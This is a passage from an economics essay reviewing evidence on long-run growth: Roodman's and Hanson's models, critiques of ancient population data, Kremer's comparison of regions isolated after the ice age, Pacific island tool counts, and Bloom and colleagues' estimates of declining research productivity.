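A 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 10 per cent, because the extra output pays for more machines, people and schooling, which produce still more output. Research spending is a constant share of output, so it also rises by about 10 per cent. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to

A^(φ_A − 1)·A^10 = A^(φ_A + 9)

The first factor is the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the second is the growth of the research budget. Growth therefore accelerates for any φ_A above −9, including Roodman's figure of −3 for the United States, but it accelerates more slowly when ideas are harder to find. In the version of the model he uses to interpret his estimates, a φ_A of −3 corresponds to a B of only about 0.15.

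The result depends heavily on population. If population is fixed and only capital and skills keep pace with output, Y is A^2.5 instead of A^10, and growth accelerates only if φ_A is above about −1.5. With a value of −3, growth slows. Richer societies have stopped having more children, so the American evidence and a stable population imply a slowdown, unless something else that output can buy takes the role of people.

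### Roodman's reading of the singularity

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite in 2047 or at any other time. He follows Johansen and Sornette, who treat a singularity as a sign that a model is being applied outside the range where it works and that some change of regime is coming. He looks for factors that can safely be left out of the equation at ordinary growth rates but not at extreme ones.

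The equation assumes that new ideas and investments spread instantly, which may be close enough when growth is 1 per cent a year but probably not when it is 1 per cent an hour. Accounting for the delay would prevent infinite output but still allow an enormous increase, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such an increase. The equation also fixes the shares of output that people consume and invest, although people would surely change these shares as growth accelerated.

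Output accelerates to infinity in one version of the model, but depleting natural resources could make it collapse instead. In one simulation, Roodman lets the stock of resources renew slowly while economic activity depletes it. The slow renewal brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then exhausts its resources and output falls to zero.

Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than growth theory usually assumes. Many economists expect global growth to settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. He thinks the long record should make them less sure of that forecast, but he does not ask them to adopt his instead. He notes that standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows steadily. Population is the natural candidate, but US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent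 in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at much the same pace.

The case against assuming that growth will stay steady is stronger than the case for any particular explosion. Growth has changed speed dramatically before, so two centuries of steady growth in one leading economy are weak evidence that it never will again. But the doomsday equation failed because people stopped having larger families as their incomes rose, and Roodman's equation has no term for that change either.

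## Weak historical data and rival readings of the growth record

Kremer, von Foerster and Roodman all fitted their curves mainly to centuries in which almost nobody counted people, let alone output. The first modern censuses date from the late eighteenth century, and most countries had none until the nineteenth. For earlier dates, researchers depend on estimates by a few scholars, who often copied or adjusted one another's numbers.

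### Where the ancient figures come from

The oldest figures in Kremer's and Roodman's series come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Deevey put the human population at 125,000 in one million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. For 300,000 BC, he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre and an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. Roodman uses Deevey's figures because he thinks nobody has clearly improved on them.

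Both rely on McEvedy and Jones's atlas from 10,000 BC onwards. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Published world population totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are right because the estimates are not independent. HYDE, a database built for climate modelling, gives uncertainty ranges of plus or minus 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

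Estimating output also requires income per person. Maddison's income figures go back to AD 1. De Long extended his own series to one million BC, with no income data for most of that time. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, incomes were about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth, and he applied this relationship to Kremer's ancient population growth rates. He therefore calculated ancient output by multiplying population by an income inferred from population growth.

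Roodman doubts that a relationship from when people were escaping Malthusian conditions also held when they lived under them. De Long's method and Maddison's figures differ even on whether incomes rose or fell in the first millennium. The growth rates below combine each set of income estimates with Kremer's population figures.

| Source of incomes | Income per person in AD 1, 1000 and 1500 | Output growth, AD 1–1000 (% a year) | Output growth, 1000–1500 (% a year) |
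|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | $467, $453, $566 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| De Long's method | $404, $494, $512 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Growth more than triples after the year 1000 with Maddison's income figures and rises by a little over half with De Long's. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* infers a scale exponent B of 0.5 to 0.75 from De Long's series, but much of that result must come from the population figures he started with.

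### Guinnane's critique of the population totals

The atlas can be badly wrong even about a country with good records. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) compares the atlas's figures for England and Wales with those of E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield, who worked backwards from the 1841 census using estimates of births, deaths and migration.

| Period | McEvedy and Jones (% a year) | Wrigley and Schofield (% a year) |
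|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Between 1650 and 1700, the population rises by 14 per cent in the atlas and falls by about 3 per cent in the later work. After 1700, growth slows in one series and speeds up in the other.

For most of the world, McEvedy and Jones had much less evidence, and they admitted it: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." The earliest evidence they cite for Burma is a count of houses in 1783, but their figures for the country begin in 400 BC. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. In 35 per cent of the countries they cover, their population estimate exactly doubles between AD 1 and 1000. Errors from applying the same assumption to many countries do not cancel out in a world total the way independent errors partly would.

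Guinnane also finds that McEvedy and Jones chose some figures to fit a curve. They preferred their world total for AD 1, about 100 million below the accepted figure for AD 1000, partly because it suited the exponential growth they believed had taken place. Kremer had thought it unlikely that his source had this kind of problem. Anyone who fits a curve to these numbers is partly recovering the compilers' view of history. Interpolation carries the same risk, because a regression treats each filled-in figure as a new observation even though it reflects only the assumption used to fill the gap.

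Whether growth seems to accelerate depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. With Kremer's figure of 170 million, population grows by 0.037 per cent a year over the previous ten thousand years and by 0.061 per cent over the next fifteen hundred. If the true figure was 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, and the acceleration disappears. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the essay with Garfinkel, finds an error of this size quite plausible.

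Ashraf and Galor's test of the Malthusian assumption depends on the same atlas. Where the atlas gives only a regional total, they assigned every modern country in the region the same population density. When Guinnane removed these countries, the main result was still statistically significant, but the size of the estimated effect changed greatly.

### Hanson's growth modes

Some economists read the same record as a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, models world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials:

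y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term is a growth mode with a starting size c and a fixed doubling time D, so no single mode accelerates. Total growth speeds up when a faster mode, previously too small to notice, overtakes a slower one.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Becomes the largest term | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
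| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | not included |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years |

The 58-year mode seems to be included only because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual for a simple sum of modes to reproduce. Hanson's preferred version drops it and combines successive modes x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). This is ordinary addition when a is 1. Higher values make the transition sharper, and values near zero make it very slow. He estimates a at 2.4 for the transition to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the transition to industry.

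Both versions miss the data by less than 2 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. But they have eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has at most three, so a closer fit is to be expected.

The hunting mode also rests on very little data. Hanson replaced Deevey's figures with two newer estimates, one of which put the population at half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman found that the area and density stated in the source multiply to 9.65 million. If 9.65 million is correct, there were more people then than in 10,000 BC, and the data no longer show steady growth among hunters. But half a million may be about right if the source's mistake is in the density.

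To forecast the next era, Hanson assumes it will differ from the present one about as much as earlier eras differed from each other. In his preferred version, growth in each era is between about 150 and 240 times as fast as in the era before. Dividing the present doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The forecast relies on three such ratios, one of which compares the growth of human hunters with that of animal brains.

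The timing is less certain. If the industrial era multiplied output by as much as earlier eras did, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tested the models using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that world output would grow by a factor of 35 over the following century, and his preferred version predicted a factor of 22. Output actually grew by a factor of 37.

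The preferred version implies that the doubling time of output should be falling from about 15 years in 2000 towards 6.3 years, but output took about 19 years to double after 2000. A model of steady exponential eras therefore fits recent growth as poorly as Roodman's curve does.

### Garfinkel's tests

Garfinkel set out to test whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He uses the name "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis" for the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Kremer's population series, as reproduced in Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), does not show a steady rise in the growth rate.

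| Period | Population (millions) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09 |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.18 |
| 1700–1800 | 610 to 900 | 0.39 |

Population grew faster in the last millennium BC than in either of the next two periods. Most of the clear acceleration in the table comes with the arrival of farming and after 1500.

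Garfinkel estimated B from this kind of data, starting in 10,000 BC and adding one observation at a time. B was not significantly above zero until about 1750, though it was significantly below 1. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the period, but this depended largely on the observation for 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. He also found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 5000 BC to a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution better than a hyperbola with B set to 1.

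Regressions on the whole record can't show whether growth accelerated gradually, because a single jump in the growth rate is enough to produce a positive B. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2 per cent a year afterwards. Growth accelerates only at that one date, but a regression still gives a B significantly above zero.

Garfinkel also looked at newer studies that estimate regional populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and human bones. Most of their graphs show a short burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to intensive farming, and in many the population then levels off or declines. He read these results from the published graphs and did not analyse the data. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the studies don't help in choosing between the two readings.

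### Roodman's reply and what remains in dispute

In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that it mostly tests whether B equals 1. Kremer's result was B = 1, but growth accelerates at any B above zero. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is positive is the more important question, and said he had started with B = 1 and never fully revised the essay.

His results provide much less evidence on that question. With data up to 1700, his range for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value but includes both zero and substantial acceleration. Its upper end is close to Roodman's population estimate of 0.56. The pre-industrial data are too weak either to show acceleration or to rule it out.

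Roodman also thought Garfinkel's invented world was unfair to Kremer. A curve of the wrong shape tends to miss in the same direction for long stretches, and Kremer had checked his errors for such patterns. But when Roodman fits his own model to output up to 1700, it gives only about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes may be over.

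Garfinkel and Christiano still disagree about what to assume when the data are this poor. Christiano favours continuous but noisy acceleration because it needs fewer parameters and because growth after 1500, for which the data are better, fits a series of exponentials very badly. Garfinkel replies that a change from one kind of economy to another need not look like a sum of exponentials while it is happening. He gives more weight to economic historians, most of whom, as far as he can tell, treat the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. The revolution began in Britain at a time when China had roughly thirty times as many people but was making little technical progress. Christiano regards a British lead of a few centuries as ordinary noise in a model whose dates can easily be off by 500 years.

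Neither reading makes it safe to assume steady future growth. Garfinkel thinks two past jumps in the growth rate could justify putting the probability of at least one more above 50 per cent. *A note on historical economic growth* makes a similar argument from Hanson's forecast, but concedes there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

### One feedback or several causes

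If a single feedback between population and ideas operated throughout, the pre-industrial record can be used to estimate r, the return to research. In Kremer's Malthusian model with λ at 1, r equals the exponent on land divided by 1 − B. With his land exponent of one third, Garfinkel's range for B implies an r between about 0.28 and 0.67. A B of zero gives one third, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the modern American economy. Exponential growth before 1700 would therefore be compatible with people inventing things throughout, if new ideas became harder to find just fast enough to offset the growing number of inventors.

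But with a return that low, the feedback alone could not have produced the Industrial Revolution, because a larger population would not have raised the growth rate. Something else would have had to change, such as the exponents or the sources of growth.

Garfinkel thinks the sources of growth changed between eras. He attributes much of China's growth before 1800 to new crops such as maize, newly cultivated land such as drained marshes, and better allocation of resources, and he argues that coal and other fossil fuels later removed a limit on the energy available to each worker. On this reading, fitting one curve across all the eras probably overstates the return to research, because some of the growth came from these sources rather than from more inventors.

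Hanson suggests a view between the two, in which a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Scale would then matter a great deal at the rare transitions but hardly at all between them, so no constant r could describe both.

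## Tests on separated societies and population shocks

World totals cover only one history, in which many other things changed along with population. Kremer also ran his regression separately on Europe, China and India from 200 BC to 1975, and growth rose with population in all three. But inventions travelled between these regions, so they are not really separate tests. A better test would compare societies that started alike, differed in size and never exchanged ideas.

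### Regions cut off by rising seas

The end of the last ice age nearly created that comparison. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer reasons that if every region began with the same technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors from the start. By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, they should have had better technology and denser populations. If technology improves regardless of population, land area should make no difference.

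| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | none given |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. By Kremer's account, the Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated the island.

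A random ordering of the four inhabited regions would match their order by land area one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. These odds overstate the evidence, because the regions differed in more than size. Eurasia had many more wild plants and animals suited to farming, and Ashraf and Galor use this kind of variation to explain why some places began farming early. A head start in farming could have produced the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference, and five observations cannot separate the two explanations. Tasmania and Flinders Island also shared Australia's history until the sea rose and separated them, so they are not fully independent cases.

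The last column of the table comes from a stricter test. Kremer assumed equally good land everywhere and set λ and φ to 1, then chose the pace of invention that gives the Old World its actual density. His predictions for Australia and Tasmania are about right, mainly because the model produces almost no change in such small places. The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The fit is also fragile, because a pace of invention 1 per cent faster would have made Old World density infinite before 1500. The pace he needs is more than six times what his regressions on world population imply.

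Kremer gets a closer match by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, which raises his prediction for the Americas to about 0.2. The economist David Romer pointed out to him that a φ above 1 and a λ below 1 could also match the Americas, though modern data contradict a φ above 1. The regional comparison therefore supports a positive λ but doesn't determine its size.

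### Did Tasmania lose technology?

Kremer's argument requires only that Tasmanians invented slowly. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that isolation made them lose skills they already had. In his model, each young person tries to copy the most skilled member of the older generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few end up more skilled. In a large group, so many people try that at least one is likely to match or surpass the person they copied. In a small group even the best learner usually falls short, and average skill declines over the generations.

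Henrich's choice of distribution for the copying errors gives a simple formula:

change in average skill per generation = −a + b·(0.577 + ln N)

Skill stays level when N = e^(a/b − 0.577), where N is the number of people who learn from one another, a is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and b is how much the copies vary. This takes about 1,700 people if a is eight times b, and about 4,500 if a is nine times b. Estimates of Tasmania's population cover much the same range, so a small difference in how hard a skill is to copy could determine whether it survives there.

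A larger population helps less in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. Each doubling of the population N adds the same amount to the change in skill, whereas in Kremer's model, with λ = 1, it doubles the flow of ideas. So even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his account does not supply a value for λ.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the history. In the model, the link between population and skill depends on people copying the best practitioner. It disappears if they instead copy their parents or the most common method, and studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents.

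Bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes after that, all of which were harder to produce. If they had been losing their most difficult skills, they should have lost the skills for making these things first.

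This is a serious problem for Henrich's account, but less of one for Kremer's. Tasmanians could have kept all the technology they had in 10,000 BC and still fallen behind the mainland because they invented less. Kremer notes that they probably invented a crude boat at about the time they gave up bone tools.

Experiments have not supported the copying mechanism either. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing those of earlier participants. Planes flew further over successive rounds when people saw one earlier maker's work, but not when they saw two or four makers' work, possibly because there was too much to remember. But the groups were tiny and the task was short, so the result is weak evidence about whole societies over centuries.

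### Tools on Pacific islands

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the tools that ten Pacific island societies used for fishing and other marine foraging. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports their finding that larger populations had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71.

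*Poisson Regression* (2025) reanalyses the tool counts, accounting for how much contact each society had with others. A 1 per cent larger population is associated with about 0.26 per cent more tools (likely range 0.20 to 0.33), so doubling the population is associated with about 20 per cent more. At the average population, societies with a lot of contact had about a third more tools than isolated ones.

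Hawaii's population was thirty times that of most of the others, but the relationship between population and number of tools does not depend on including it. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the same figures has a slope of 0.27 with Hawaii and 0.34 without it. The figures vary widely around the line, however. Chuuk and the Trobriand Islands had similar populations and similar levels of contact, yet Chuuk had 40 tools and the Trobriands had 19.

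The slope resembles r more than λ because a toolkit is an accumulated stock, not a yearly flow of inventions. If islands with different but constant populations started with almost no technology and invented for equally long without sharing anything, their technology would end up proportional to population raised to the power r under the idea production function with a positive β. But the actual islanders arrived with tools and exchanged ideas, and nobody knows whether twice as many kinds of tool means twice the technology. The similarity between 0.26 and Bloom and colleagues' modern return of roughly 1/3 is probably a coincidence.

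Causation could also run the other way, since better tools feed more people. In the Malthusian equation, technology is proportional to population raised to the exponent on land. With Kremer's exponent of one third, islands of equal area would show a slope of about 0.33 even if population had no effect on invention. Kline and Boyd's comparison is less exposed to this problem because the islands differ in area, so much of the variation in population has nothing to do with tools. However, the refit does not include land area.

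Wider samples give mixed results. In Collard and colleagues' study of 40 farming and herding societies on several continents, population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 per cent of the variation in total tool parts. The effect remained when the researchers added rainfall and temperature as measures of the risk of food shortage. An earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups had found an effect of that risk but none of population.

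Kline and Boyd objected that the hunter-gatherer figures ignored contact between groups and therefore miscounted the people who shared ideas. Collard and colleagues replied that their figures for farmers have the same flaw but still show an effect of population. They suggested instead that food production changes which factors matter, that hunter-gatherers share information better, or that population has little influence until a group exceeds roughly 12,000 people. Any of these explanations would be a problem for Kremer's argument, because people were hunter-gatherers for almost all of the million years he studied.

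In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one rival explanation. Only two of them, Kline and Boyd's and the 40-society study, supported an effect of population. They add that neither study controlled for specialisation. A full-time blacksmith in a larger society gets more practice, and so may make more complicated things without anyone copying from a larger pool of experts.

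That objection matters for Henrich's mechanism but not for λ, which already includes any gain from specialisation. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* separates two other effects that tool counts combine. Larger groups contain more inventors, and they are less likely to forget a tool because more people know it. The idea production function includes invention but has no term for forgetting. The Pacific evidence makes a positive effect of population more likely, at least among farmers, but I would not be comfortable estimating either exponent from only ten islands.

 

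### Whether technology raised population or income

Kremer's model also depends on better technology increasing population, and Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries supports this link. They estimate effects for the 31 countries with income figures for 1500.

| A 1 per cent increase in | Population density | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Time since farming began | +1.34% | +0.16% |
| Land productivity | +0.58% | +0.04% |

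The sample is small, though, and the estimate for farming is compatible with an income effect anywhere from zero to about 0.4 per cent. For population density, Ashraf and Galor had data on 96 countries and could use the number of domesticable species to separate cause from effect. They found a larger effect of 2.08 per cent. Too few countries had income data for them to do the same for income.

The income figures come from Maddison. If he had filled gaps by assuming similar living standards everywhere, the test would be circular, so Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries with identical incomes. This raised the estimated effect of early farming on income in the year 1000 from 0.07 to 0.12 per cent and made it marginally significant, but it was still far smaller than the effect on density. They also found that countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1 became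 more densely populated over the next thousand years, with little change in income.

These results concern how technology affected population, so they do not estimate λ or r. They also cover only the 1,500 years before 1500. For the period before farming, Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, conclude from archaeological studies that climate drove population and that technology had at most a faint effect. Early world population totals such as Deevey's depend on the size of the inhabited area, so they rise when people settle an empty continent, even if those people invented nothing.

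In Dow and Reed's model, foragers get better only at using the foods they already eat, and eventually they reach a limit. A better climate raises the population until it becomes worthwhile to try other foods, and people then develop techniques for those. More people still lead to more innovation, but in occasional bursts that depend on the climate, so no constant λ would describe the relationship.

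### Sudden changes in population

A war, an epidemic or a forced migration can change population for reasons unrelated to technology, which removes the problem of reverse causation. But these shocks can also affect invention by changing income. Whereas income can stay level when technology raises population, it falls when extra people arrive on the same land, and poorer people may invent less.

Kremer works out when this would outweigh the benefit of having more inventors. If the exponent on land is one third, total invention falls only if each person's inventiveness rises faster than the cube of income. In an economy with capital and a land exponent of 0.1, inventiveness would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income. So a population shock should normally speed up invention, though by less than λ alone would imply.

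Michael Peters (2022), in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, studied the roughly 8 million ethnic Germans who were expelled from Eastern Europe and settled in West Germany after the Second World War, raising its population by almost 20 per cent. He compared counties that received many expellees with counties that received few, and found that the expellees had a lasting positive effect on local population, manufacturing employment and income per person. He then used these differences to estimate a model of the whole economy, in which the settlement raised West German income per person by about 12 per cent after 25 years.

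That figure can be compared with what earlier estimates of the exponents imply. Suppose that technology would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year and that research effort rose permanently by 20 per cent. Kremer's λ of 1.2 and φ of 0.4 then imply technology about 11 per cent higher after 25 years, and eventually 44 per cent higher. Bloom and colleagues' values imply about 5 per cent after 25 years and eventually 6 per cent. A single figure after 25 years depends on both λ and r, so it cannot identify either, but this one is closer to what Kremer's exponents imply.

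The match is weaker evidence for a high return than it looks. Peters measures income, which can also rise because workers leave farms for factories or because a larger local market attracts more firms. West German firms could use foreign inventions too, so a 20 per cent rise in West Germany's population increased the number of people producing the ideas they used by a much smaller percentage.

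## Research effort and productivity growth since the 1930s

The return of roughly 1/3 for the American economy comes from Bloom and colleagues, who compared research spending with productivity growth since the 1930s. They found that research effort had risen enormously while growth had not.

### Growth per researcher

The accounting starts from an identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

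Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 100,000 researchers produce TFP growth of 2 per cent a year, and a generation later it takes 200,000 to produce the same 2 per cent, research productivity has halved. In Romer's 1990 model, research productivity would have stayed constant, so doubling the number of researchers would have doubled growth.

Bloom and colleagues calculate an "effective number of researchers" from spending rather than a headcount. They take the national accounts' figure for investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films, and divide it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If those earnings average $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million has 100 effective researchers, even if half of the money went on equipment.

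The average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. If so, the pay of equally able graduates rose faster than the earnings series shows, and the calculation overstates the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead of earnings.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3 per cent a year, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 per cent a year.

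Getting from there to β takes one more growth rate, because with λ set to 1, research productivity falls at β times the rate at which technology grows. TFP grew by about 1.5 per cent a year, which gives

β = 5.1 / 1.5 = 3.4

This figure comes from the 2017 version of the study. The figure in the 2020 version is 3.1, and average TFP growth of 1.65 per cent instead of 1.5 would be enough to explain the difference. American technology roughly tripled while research productivity fell to about a fortieth of its initial level.

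The estimate of β also depends on the period. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. If TFP grew by 1.5 per cent a year throughout, β is about 3.5 over the longer period and 1.8 over the shorter one. The shorter estimate is less reliable because TFP growth recovered in the 1990s, and that recovery has a large effect on a comparison over only two decades. Still, a β of 3.1 is an average over seventy years in which the relationship between research productivity and TFP was not very stable.

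### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

Bloom and colleagues also looked at narrower fields in which they could measure both research and its results.

| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 (3.1 in the 2020 version) |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |
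| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 12 | 6.8 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | none |
| Public firms, by sales | three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | 1.1 |

The chip case uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

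For crops, the measure of research output is yield per acre on American farms, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The estimates of β vary widely depending on which research is included. Work on pesticides and herbicides grew more slowly than work on seeds, so including it lowers β for every crop. For cotton it makes β negative, because total research rose by only 70 per cent while yield growth sped up.

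The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, although drug companies now do about nine times as much research. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered. Counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates. Each publication reporting a clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. These cases have no β because their results are counts of drugs or years of life, not growth rates.

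The firm data cover more of the economy but measure ideas less well. Among 469 public companies with data for three decades, about 4 per cent had roughly constant research productivity and 12 per cent had rising productivity. But sales can grow for many reasons besides invention, and companies tend to grow quickly when young and more slowly later, which would look like falling research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find.

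### Why β is small for chips

Chips have by far the lowest positive β in the table, even though they needed 18 times as many researchers, because they improved so much. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 per cent a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

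Each doubling of the transistor count raised the number of researchers needed to keep it growing at the same rate by only about 14 per cent. With a β of 3.1, doubling American TFP multiplies the number needed to maintain its growth rate by 8.6. Bloom and colleagues attribute the huge increase in chip research to demand from the many industries that use chips, which made it worth paying for ever more researchers even as each one contributed less to the growth rate.

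The β of 0.2 is specific to transistor counts, though. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the tenth root of its transistor count, usefulness grows by 3.5 per cent a year, research productivity still falls by 6.8 per cent a year, and β becomes 2. Doubling a transistor count is a very different achievement from doubling the productivity of an economy, so the table doesn't show that ideas about chips are fifteen times easier to find than ideas in general.

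The choice of exponential growth as the benchmark also matters. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* commentary questions why anyone should expect a constant number of researchers to produce it. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their study. Measuring absolute gains instead reverses the result for chips, where a researcher in 2014 added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as a researcher in 1971. It changes the result much less for the whole economy, where each researcher's absolute contribution to TFP also fell, by a factor of about 14.

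### Dividing by wages or by prices

An example shows why Roodman gets a higher β, 4.0, when he divides the same spending by consumer prices. Imagine an economy with a constant population in which technology, wages and output all grow by 2 per cent a year, and research takes a constant share of output. Dividing research spending by wages gives a constant number of researchers, so research productivity is constant and β is 0. Dividing the same spending by prices gives research effort that grows by 2 per cent a year, so research productivity falls by 2 per cent a year and β is 1.

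Changing the unit therefore adds about 1 to β if wages keep pace with technology. Roodman's figure is 0.9 higher than the published one, so the two estimates hardly disagree about how hard ideas are to find. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages because they want to know whether a constant number of people can sustain growth. In Roodman's model, research uses up part of the economy's output, so the relevant quantity is how much output the spending could buy.

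Mixing them up leads to errors in forecasts. If real research spending grows by 4 per cent a year, Roodman's β implies long-run TFP growth of 1 per cent. Applying the wage-based β to the same spending would give 1.3 per cent.

The assumption about λ matters less for the return. Setting λ to 0.75 would lower the 2017 estimate of β from 3.4 to about 2.7, but the return would stay a little under 0.3.

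### Selection, missing research and time lags

Bloom and colleagues chose cases with good records, which may come from older fields whose best ideas have already been found. Growth might come mainly from opening new fields, as when electricity followed steam. Research productivity could then fall within every field without falling for the economy as a whole. The main evidence against this is the aggregate figures, which include new fields and still show a steep decline in research productivity.

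The blog Nintil checked whether the choice of companies drives the chip result and found that it affects the size of the decline. Counting only Intel's chip research makes measured research productivity fall by a factor of 347, because Intel had only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Nintil instead looked at the manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment, which leaves out the cost of designing chips. Their effective research rose by a factor of 8 between 1995 and 2015. That implies a β of about 0.3 if transistor counts kept doubling every two years, so the estimate stays low and research productivity still declines. Nintil also cites a 2020 study that applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found a similar decline.

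A more serious gap in the aggregate estimate is that it includes only American research, although American firms also use foreign ideas. If research grew faster in the rest of the world than in the United States, as it has in recent decades in countries such as South Korea and China, the true β is higher than 3.1, by about 0.67 for each extra percentage point of annual growth in effort. The chip case avoids most of this problem because it includes companies from around the world.

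Missing early research would bias β in the other direction. Much invention in the 1930s may have happened in workshops that recorded no research budget. If true effort in that decade was twice the recorded amount, the 2017 estimate falls from 3.4 to about 2.8.

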